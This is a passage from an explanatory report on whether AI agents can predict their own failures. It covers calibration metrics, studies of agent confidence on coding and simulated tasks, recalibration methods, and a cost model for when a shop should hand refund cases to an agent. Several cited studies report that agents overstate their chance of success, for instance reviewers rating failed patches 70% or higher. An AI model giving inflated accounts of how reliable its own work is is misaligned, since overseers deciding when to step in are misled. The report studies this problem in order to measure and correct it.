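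METR's estimates of the 50% horizon reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the second estimate is a lower bound. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

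The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the 50% horizon has doubled every 89 days, or about three months, since 2024. The 80% horizon may therefore be growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, but the two estimates come from different analyses, and METR's predates the March correction.

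Even the 80% horizon doesn't distinguish agent A from agent B. It is the task length at which an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and the agent could fail the same 20% every time or a different 20% on each run.

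## How is calibration measured over a task of many steps?

The shop can't predict agent B's failures from the type of case, but it could still catch some of them if the agent's confidence were lower on the attempts that go wrong. To check, it needs the agent's confidence on each test case and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table gives both for ten imaginary cases, along with the square of the difference between them.

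| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the cases into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate. Here each level of confidence gets its own bin:

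```
ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in bin) × |success rate − average confidence|
    = 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.6| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.2|
    = 0.16
```

The Brier score is the average of the squared differences:

```
Brier score = mean of (confidence − outcome)² = 1.76 / 10 = 0.176
```

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It takes every possible pair of one success and one failure, and counts how often the success had the higher confidence. A tie counts as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs:

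```
AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + half of the ties) / all pairs
      = (15 + 3) / 24
      = 0.75
```

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the other two measures, lower is better, although the Princeton tracker reverses them so that higher is better.

Suppose a second agent gets the same ten results but states 60% every time. Its ECE is zero because 60% of its cases succeed. But its AUROC is 0.5, and its Brier score of 0.24 is worse than the first agent's. Like the earlier agent that stated 62% on every case, it doesn't help staff choose which cases to check.

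*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proves that always stating the average success rate gives a calibration error of zero on any set of tasks, and notes that calibration depends on the mix of tasks. Agent A, which always fails the same 20% of cases, would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 80% confidence on every case, but it would be overconfident by 80 percentage points on the cases it fails. If the shop started selling something that produced more of those cases, the agent's calibration would get worse even though the agent hadn't changed.

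### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Suppose an agent has a true chance p of succeeding and states confidence c. Its expected Brier score is:

```
p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²  =  p × (1 − p) + (c − p)²
```

The agent's choice of c affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p, so the agent gets the lowest expected score by stating the true probability. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. If the score used the plain difference instead of its square, stating 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, which would reward the agent for claiming certainty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the Brier score to train agents for this reason.

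The Brier score also combines calibration with discrimination. For the ten cases, it breaks down as follows:

```
miscalibration − separation + unavoidable uncertainty
    = 0.026 − 0.090 + 0.240
    = 0.176
```

The agent that always states 60% has no miscalibration and no separation, so it is left with 0.24.

AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE, because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If the first agent stated 99%, 98% and 97% instead of 90%, 60% and 20%, its AUROC would still be 0.75. A company therefore needs AUROC to check whether it can use confidence to pick out doubtful cases, and a calibration measure to check whether it can take the percentages literally.

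Companies will usually have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

### Where the confidence comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the agent for one, which adds only a line of output and works with any model. But the answer depends on how the question is worded. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a poor answer could mean the model either can't detect its own uncertainty or expresses it badly.

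Confidence can also be estimated from agreement between repeated attempts. If 12 of 16 attempts give the same answer, that answer gets 75% confidence. Matta and colleagues tested this on 1,500 factual questions with an open Qwen model. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.825 and was much better calibrated than stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.559 and was nearly always close to 100%. But agreement didn't always behave like a probability. On 31% of two-part questions, the model's answers agreed more on the full question than on the second part with the first answer supplied, although the latter is strictly easier.

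Agreement between repeated attempts is harder to use with agents. Sixteen attempts at each of 20 steps would take 320 model calls, and the shop can't repeat a refund 16 times to see whether the attempts agree. It could compare proposed tool calls before running any of them, but software would then have to identify which tool calls amount to the same action.

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of the whole output, which is usually adjusted for length. Some suppliers don't reveal token probabilities, and they can be low for harmless reasons, such as when there are many good ways to word a reply. Even so, with Hathidara's small Qwen agent, before any special training, a measure based on token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three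 simulated environments.

Finally, a separate model can estimate the chance of success from the trajectory. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built one at Salesforce. It calculates 48 features, mostly from token probabilities, such as how much they change between steps and vary within a step. A simple statistical model then combines the features into a single probability. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its ECE was 0.102, compared with 0.454 for stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.593.

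The comparison somewhat favours the separate model, because it was trained on runs with known outcomes and the stated confidence was not. A standard correction that only rescales token probabilities reduced their ECE on GPQA to about 0.14, which is most of the improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the separate model cut ECE from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Much of that calibration gain may come from training the model to predict that agents usually get these questions wrong.

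### Confidence in steps and confidence in the task

An agent can give a confidence figure for each step, but multiplying these figures can give the wrong probability that the whole task succeeds. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show why with a coin example in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

Even if an agent's confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, multiplying those confidences can give the wrong probability that the whole task succeeds when the steps depend on each other. Suppose a task succeeds only if both of its steps do, and the agent correctly gives each step a 50% chance. The product is 25%. But if one coin toss decides both steps, so that both succeed on heads and both fail on tails, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the task never succeeds.

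What the product leaves out is the correlation between the steps, r:

```
chance that both succeed = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))
```

With both chances at 50%, this gives 50% when r is 1, 25% when r is 0, and 0% when r is −1. Real steps often fail together. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, for example, it will probably also calculate the wrong amount.

Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which a built-in planner can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all 20 were correct. In fact, all 20 were correct in 62% of runs, because correct steps tended to occur in the same runs.

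Inaccurate confidence in individual steps can be a bigger problem than correlated errors. In another experiment, an older Qwen model answered chains of four unrelated questions, with 150 chains in each of four set-ups. Multiplying its stated confidences gave an expected 65% to 91% of chains entirely correct, depending on the set-up, but only 29% to 42% were. Only one set-up showed any sign of correlated errors, and that correlation was weak and could have been due to chance. Even there, Lin and colleagues estimated that overconfidence about single answers accounted for nearly ten times as much of the error as the correlation did.

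Agents can also repair earlier mistakes, so a failed step doesn't always mean a failed task. An agent that opens the wrong order can still notice and issue the right refund. In ALFWorld, about six in ten runs with an error later returned to where they had been before it. But only 8% to 10% of the runs with an error succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps the agent had used to recover. Both models had stated about 85% confidence in the action that was their first error.

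Calling a step successful whenever the task can still succeed afterwards would make the chances multiply correctly, provided that each one assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. But nobody can observe during a run whether the task can still succeed, so this definition only restates the question.

### Scoring forecasts during the run

A more direct approach is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed, then compare its answers with the final result. Lin and colleagues call each of these points a checkpoint and their measure the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. It groups the forecasts from all checkpoints into bins by confidence:

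```
TC-ECE = sum over bins of
         (share of checkpoints in bin) × |share whose run succeeded − average forecast|
```

This is ordinary ECE with checkpoints in place of tasks. Nobody has to label individual steps as right or wrong, and the measure allows for repairs because only the final result counts.

But pooling all the checkpoints can hide errors. Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance of success at 50 early checkpoints, and 40 of them belong to runs that succeed. It forecasts the same at 50 late checkpoints, but only 20 belong to runs that succeed. Overall, 60 of the 100 checkpoints belong to successful runs, which matches the forecast, so TC-ECE is zero. Yet the agent was 20 points underconfident early and 20 points overconfident later, when a person might have been deciding whether to step in.

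Lin and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each checkpoint position separately as well, and reporting the signed gap:

```
gap at step t = average forecast at step t − success rate of the runs that reach step t
```

A positive gap means overconfidence. Unlike ECE, the gap shows the direction of the error.

### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues had four models state their chance of eventual success at every step of a task. Two models answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, with at most six steps per question. The other two attempted ALFWorld tasks, with at most 50 steps per task.

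The researchers compared these forecasts with a baseline based only on the step number and how often agents in other runs succeeded after reaching that step.

| Model and task | TC-ECE of stated confidence | Early gap | Late gap | Did confidence rank runs better than the step number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −10 points | +29 points | Not clearly |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +25 points | +61 points | Yes |
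| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −12 points | +42 points | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +30 points | +83 points | No |

"Late" means the last three possible steps in HotpotQA and the last ten in ALFWorld. All four models were overconfident in these late steps, more so than at the start. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated, although Gemini's late gap comes from only 13 checkpoints.

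Stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number. On the long ALFWorld tasks, the step number was better calibrated and also much better at separating successes from failures. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for stated confidence. Llama's 0.293 is well below chance, which means Llama tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed.

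These results show that a company should make this comparison on its own tasks before paying for anything more elaborate. They don't show that stated confidence is useless in general, because the long runs used two small open models, and on HotpotQA, Gemini's confidence carried information that the step number lacked.

Correcting the forecasts afterwards didn't solve the problem either. Lin and colleagues used past results to learn which success rate went with each stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-32B, the correction cut TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gap at the sixth step grew from 32 to 41 points because the correction treated a forecast of 60% the same way at every step. For Llama, the correction cut TC-ECE to less than 0.001 by giving nearly every checkpoint the same low forecast. The corrected forecasts had an AUROC of 0.498, so they were about as good as chance at telling successes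 from failures, like those of the agent that always states its average.

### Long runs and the tasks that remain

The step number predicts the outcome so well in ALFWorld because successful runs finish early, while failing ones continue until they run out of steps. Runs on the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time. Runs on the hardest type took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A confidence measure that falls as a run gets longer will therefore look good, even if it contains no other information about the agent's work.

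Hathidara found the same effect in a different set of tests. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. In two of the three environments, it beat the stated confidence of a specially trained agent. To remove this effect, Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and the same step, so that neither task difficulty nor run length could explain why one attempt got a higher score.

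For a fair comparison, the baseline must use only information available during the run. A run's total length is a strong clue to its outcome, but nobody knows it until the run ends. When Lin and colleagues gave their HotpotQA baseline the total length, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. A test that allowed this would overstate how well the baseline could perform for a company during a run.

The set of tasks also changes from step to step. All 300 of Qwen2.5-32B's HotpotQA runs had a first step, and 66% of them succeeded. Only 15 reached the sixth step, and two of those succeeded. The agent's average forecast of success was 49% at the first step, 84% at the third and 45% at the sixth. It was badly overconfident at the sixth step because nearly all the runs still going would fail, yet its average forecast was only four points lower than at the first step.

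A company can create a similar problem by acting on the forecasts. If the shop stops every run with a forecast below 40%, later checkpoints will include only runs whose earlier forecasts were all 40% or higher, and nobody will learn how the stopped runs would have ended. Lin and colleagues advise switching off such interventions while measuring calibration, or correcting for them.

### Bins and small samples

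ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bins. In the ten cases at the start, the agent was overconfident when it stated 90% and underconfident when it stated 60%. If the tester used two bins, one below 50% and one above, these errors would fall into the same bin and cancel. ECE would drop from 0.16 to 0.04 with no change in the agent. AUROC and the Brier score don't use bins, so they would stay the same.

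Using many narrow bins avoids this but leaves few cases in each. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent states 50% confidence on four cases. By luck, it will often succeed on one or three of them instead of two, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate will be about 19 points. With 100 cases, the average gap would be about four points. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

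Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 cases and the common choice of 15 equal-width bins. The standard calculation systematically gave large errors. They found that bins with equal numbers of cases gave more accurate results than bins of equal width. The bias can also lead to bad decisions. When they chose a method for correcting the confidence of ten image-recognition models, the standard calculation picked the same method as their more careful reference for only three models, while their own measure did so for seven.

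A test of an agent can look larger than it is, because one run produces many checkpoints. The HotpotQA test with Qwen2.5-32B had 954 checkpoints but only 300 runs, and all the checkpoints in a run share one final result. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole runs. They also didn't report a separate ECE score for any step with fewer than 30 checkpoints, since it would have been mostly noise. This excluded the fifth and sixth steps, where the agent was most overconfident, so they reported the signed gaps for those steps along with the number of runs.

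In that test, one run in 20 reached the sixth step. At that rate, the shop would need about 2,000 test cases for 100 to get that far. It handles 2,000 conversations a day, but someone would still have to check whether each one ended correctly.

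## Can agents tell when they will fail?

Agents usually expect to succeed far more often than they do, and many are only slightly better than chance at predicting which attempts will fail. Much of the evidence comes from coding, where automated tests determine whether the work succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real changes to software projects.

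For each task, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it saw the run a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Afterwards, it reviewed the patch (the finished code changes). In one version of this review, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

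| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

In the ordinary review, 72% of the agents' estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher. A company that accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would therefore accept most of the failed ones. When the agents looked for bugs, the share of estimates this high fell to 45%.

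The reviewers were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. Their AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. The estimates made before the work scored slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence. In one task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because of uncertainty about the exact name of a setting. After seeing the patch, which failed, it estimated 82%.

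But 100 tasks are too few to show that seeing the patch does harm. GPT's 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after.

Estimates made during the run were not much better. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 37% to 17% as the work went on, but it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, so the drop was not a useful sign of failure. Gemini's estimates improved somewhat, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

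Looking for bugs may have helped two of the models find real faults. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still omit the new field, and the fix did fail. On average, Claude's confidence fell by 16 points for failed patches and 8 for successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, although the gap between failed and successful patches could be due to chance for both models. GPT's confidence fell by 12 and 11 points, so it became more pessimistic overall. The bug hunt cost $0.52 per patch and the ordinary review $0.23.

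### How much could faulty tests explain?

Some of this apparent overconfidence may come from flaws in the benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of them broken, a separate review by software engineers put the figure at 34.1%, and OpenAI estimated about 30% overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two. An agent that followed those instructions and was confident in its work would fail the test and look overconfident.

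Suppose 30 of 100 tasks reject correct work, and an agent solves half of all the tasks correctly. Fifteen of its 50 correct solutions would be on the faulty tasks, so it would score 35%. If it stated 50% confidence, it would look 15 points overconfident.

The same calculation gives a rough correction for the three models, on the assumption that they did equally well on the faulty tasks:

```
true success = measured success / 0.7
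```

| Model | Measured success | Corrected success | Predicted after | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 31% | 77% | 46 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 39% | 61% | 22 points |

Faulty tests could therefore explain a good part of the gap for GPT and Claude but little of it for Gemini. Even this correction is probably too large, because some broken tasks have weak tests, which let incomplete work pass and so make an agent look less overconfident than it is. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

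A later audit, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), found many more defects and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 403 of them, the main defect was of a kind that can make correct work fail. Under the extreme assumption that all 403 always rejected correct work, the corrected success rates would be 78% for GPT, 60% for Claude and 49% for Gemini, and only Gemini would still be clearly overconfident. But in 223 of these tasks, the repair changed only the files that control grading, for example by narrowing test runs that could time out or run out of memory, and such faults don't necessarily reject every correct patch.

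Faulty tests explain even less of the models' weakness at telling their successes from their failures. At a 30% fault rate, about 15 of GPT's 65 recorded failures would be correct work that the tests wrongly failed. If GPT's confidence was unrelated to which tests were faulty, correcting those 15 outcomes would raise its AUROC only from 0.58 to about 0.60.

Overconfidence also appears in tasks that don't depend on software tests. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 in simulated shopping, household and website tasks. The model's confidence was higher than its success rate in all of them, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66.

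### Predicting success before starting

An estimate made before the work starts is the most useful to the shop, because doubtful cases could go to staff before the agent touches them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested such estimates on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at making this distinction, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

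Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted before deciding on the next. It could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it would complete successfully would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

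Some models learned from their losses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. The models generally made sensible decisions given their own estimates, so their main problem was that the estimates were too high.

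In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, and after every tool call they estimated their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, unlike the copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that watched another agent's work in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the rest.

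SWE-bench Verified has faulty tests too. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 tasks and found that at least 59.4% of those examined had tests that reject correct work. It also cites a study in which stricter tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted. Rejecting correct work raises measured overconfidence, while accepting faulty patches lowers it, so the size of Barkan and colleagues' gaps on this benchmark is uncertain.

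More recent tests have found the same problem in other models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. The large GLM-5.2 was 13 and 15 points overconfident on two benchmarks, while the small Qwen3.5-9B was 38 and 41 points overconfident. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but by less than their actual success fell.

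In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote algorithms and predicted a range for each one's score. The score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the set-up, and most scores outside the range were below it. The predictions never improved during a run, even though the agents could see their earlier ones.

The strongest models of late 2026 need harder calibration tests. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of 642 tasks on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. An agent with that success rate could state 100% confidence on every task and be only 0.6 points overconfident, and it would have only about four failures to detect. The same model succeeded on 66.5% of attempts at the business tasks in Thinkingbox, so those tasks provide far more failures for testing its confidence.

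### Recalibrating on past outcomes

The cheapest remedy is to correct the agent's confidence using its record. One common method, Platt scaling, has three steps:

1. The company collects past attempts, each with the agent's stated confidence, s, and the outcome.
2. It fits two numbers, a and b, so that the formula below matches those outcomes as closely as possible.
3. It puts each new confidence score through the same formula.

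```
corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))
```

If an agent gave itself a 90% chance of success on each of 200 past refund cases and succeeded on 130 of them, the corrected figure for a new case where it says 90% should be close to 65%.

Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while bug hunting cut it only to 0.30. The error would probably be higher on new tasks. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor would typically be off by about 0.04 on 100 new cases, so the researchers may have fitted and scored the correction on the same tasks.

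Recalibration also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged as long as a is positive. GPT's AUROC would still be 0.58, so the reviewers would be no better at choosing which patches to check.

### Predicting success from the whole run

To improve the ranking, a predictor needs information beyond the agent's stated confidence. The predictor that Zhang and colleagues built at Salesforce uses a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which draws on 48 features of the run. These features cover the first and last steps, the length of the run, and changes in token probabilities between and within steps. The software fits a weight for each feature using past runs with known outcomes, and one version drops the features that add little. For a new run, the software multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability with the same kind of curve as Platt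 scaling.

On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the method had a calibration error of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.121 and 0.655 for stated confidence. With only 100 to 400 labelled runs, which a medium-sized company could realistically collect, the method had a lower average error than neural networks and varied less between tests.

For difficult science questions, the first and last steps were the most informative, and uncertainty at the end was an especially strong sign of failure. For simpler factual questions, the useful signals were spread more evenly across the run.

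For the shop, the main drawback is that a prediction using the last step comes after the agent has sent the refund. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the same features to unfinished runs, but they report results only for complete ones.

### Training on eventual outcomes

Hathidara changed the agent instead of adding a separate predictor. The agent was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and it worked in ALFWorld, the household simulation. Each round of training had four steps:

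1. The agent attempted each of four tasks six times, and at every step it stated its confidence that the attempt would eventually succeed.
2. At the end, every step in an attempt got the same label, Y: 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.
3. Each step earned a reward based on the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence, c.
4. Training made the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely, judging each attempt against the others at the same task by both its outcome and the quality of its confidence.

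```
reward for confidence = 1 − (c − Y)²
```

Hathidara also added small rewards for using the right format and for spreading out the confidence scores, and tried four versions of the reward. After 120 rounds, calibration error had fallen from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error.

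Discrimination also improved somewhat. Hathidara looked at only the first three steps of each attempt and took the 10% of steps in which the agent was most confident. Before training, 49% of these most confident steps belonged to successful attempts, compared with 56% to 66% after training.

The agent seems to have learned to recognise difficult tasks sooner. Its AUROC at the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, he found no detectable improvement. This kind of training might therefore help the shop with agent A, which always fails the same cases, but not with agent B, whose failures are random.

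The result was more encouraging in TextWorld, a set of text-based games. There the agent got better at telling its good attempts from its bad ones in the first few steps, although the gain disappeared over the whole run.

Part of the trained agent's confidence reflected only the step number and output length, which predict the outcome well on their own. In versions of the agent trained on recorded runs, adjusting for both reduced the AUROC of its confidence from 0.68 to 0.63 in ALFWorld and from 0.85 to 0.81 in a shopping simulation. After the same adjustment, the untrained agent's confidence predicted the outcome at close to chance level, so training had added some information beyond step number and output length.

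Training on recorded runs also made token probabilities, the better predictor before training, much less useful. In two of the three environments, they were worse than chance. A company that trained an agent this way would probably have to refit any predictor based on token probabilities.

### New tasks and new models

A correction learned from past work may not fit new work. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training their predictor on one set of questions and using it unchanged on another. The table compares this predictor with one trained on the new questions. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

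| Trained on | Used on | Calibration error, transferred | Calibration error, trained on new task | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA (linked facts) | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (hard science) | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
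| Seven benchmarks | GAIA (web and file tasks) | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

The predictor transferred well between similar kinds of question but poorly to GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, its predicted probabilities were badly wrong, but its ranking was as good as that of a predictor trained on that exam. Recalibrating on a modest sample of the new tasks would probably fix most of the error in such cases. Training on seven varied benchmarks gave better calibration on GAIA than training on GAIA itself, but slightly worse discrimination.

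Changing the model is a separate risk, which a company faces every time its supplier releases an upgrade. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studied a predictor that watches a coding run and forecasts success or failure as soon as it is at least 95% confident. The study used nearly 5,000 runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified and tested the predictor on models whose runs it hadn't trained on.

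The predictor stayed fairly well calibrated for most new models. When Cao applied one predictor to two new models, their calibration gaps typically differed by about two points for forecasts of success and four for forecasts of failure. Two errors persisted when Cao changed the training models, the tasks and the confidence threshold. Forecasts of success for GPT-5 mini were about 14 points too confident, and forecasts of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too confident.

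Cao couldn't establish that the same errors occur elsewhere. On a second benchmark, the predictor's confidence estimates for GPT-5 mini were never high enough to forecast success, and the error for Claude did not meet Cao's preset criterion for persistence. The predictor therefore still needs to be checked on each new model, even when its average results across models are good. A company could do this with past runs before letting the predictor stop live work.

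### Confidence and clarifying questions

The shop can't decide what to do next from the agent's low confidence alone. If a customer with two recent orders writes "please refund my order", the agent may be unsure because the request is ambiguous. Handing the case to staff would work, but asking the customer which order they mean would be quicker.

Matsnev had agents report, at each step, their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request. Uncertainty ranged from 0 if the goal was clear to 1 if critical details were missing. If it was 0.5 or higher, the agent asked for clarification before acting. To test this, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in a shopping simulation and in ALFWorld. If the agent asked about one of the altered tasks, it received the full instructions.

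With five models, separating the two numbers improved the agents' decisions about when to ask. In ALFWorld, the average F1 score was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. F1 combines the share of an agent's questions that were necessary with the share of unclear requests it caught. The average was still only 0.68 in ALFWorld and 0.46 in the shopping simulation.

In the shopping simulation, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the unclear requests, while GPT-5.1 did so on only 11% and went ahead with the rest. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 made most models worse but greatly improved DeepSeek's results in ALFWorld. The shop would have to choose a threshold for each model separately, using its own customers' messages.

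Matsnev also found that average task success was slightly lower when agents reported both numbers and kept them in their history (27.0%) than when they reported a single confidence score (28.6%). In some failed runs, the agent spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was clear and gave little thought to the task itself.

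## When is it worth handing a task to an agent?

Even an agent with accurate confidence will sometimes fail, so the shop has to decide how much risk of failure to accept. Suppose a correctly handled case is worth B to the shop, a failure costs it L, and a member of staff who always succeeds costs H. If the agent succeeds with probability p and costs almost nothing to run, the average value of a case is:

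```
handled by the agent:  p × B − (1 − p) × L
handled by staff:      B − H
```

The agent is the better choice when the first figure is larger, which is when:

```
p > 1 − H / (B + L)
```

For a refund case, let B be $20 and H be $10. Without the $50 cap, the agent sometimes refunds large sums by mistake. If a failure costs $180 on average, the agent needs a 95% chance of success. If the cap holds the average loss to $30, it needs only 80%.

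For an agent that succeeds on 90% of cases, the cap therefore decides whether it is worth using:

| Arrangement | Average value per case |
|---|---|
| Staff handle every case | $10 |
| Agent without the cap | $0 |
| Agent with the cap | $15 |
| Agent with the cap, which sends 20% of cases to staff | $14 |

The last row assumes that the agent still succeeds on 90% of the cases it keeps. Each case that goes to staff is worth only $5 less to the shop, so the cap is worth having even with some over-blocking.

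### What calibration adds

The shop doesn't know the agent's true chance of success on a new case, so it has to use a confidence score. With the cap in place, it would delegate every case with a score above 80%. If the agent states 90% but succeeds only 60% of the time, the shop expects $15 per case but averages $0, while staff would have earned it $10. Agents have shown overconfidence of this size in tests.

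Smaller calibration errors may do no harm. An agent that states 90% confidence and succeeds 85% of the time still earns $12.50 per case. Miscalibration leads to a wrong decision only when the stated confidence and the actual success rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, matters too. Suppose one agent states a 70% chance of success for every case and does succeed on 70% of them. None of its cases qualify, so staff handle them all and the shop earns $10 per case. Another agent also succeeds on 70% of cases overall, but it correctly states a 95% chance for half of them and a 45% chance for the other half. The 95% cases qualify and earn $17.50 each. Staff handle the rest, so the shop earns an average of $13.75 per case.

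### Chow's rule and learning to defer

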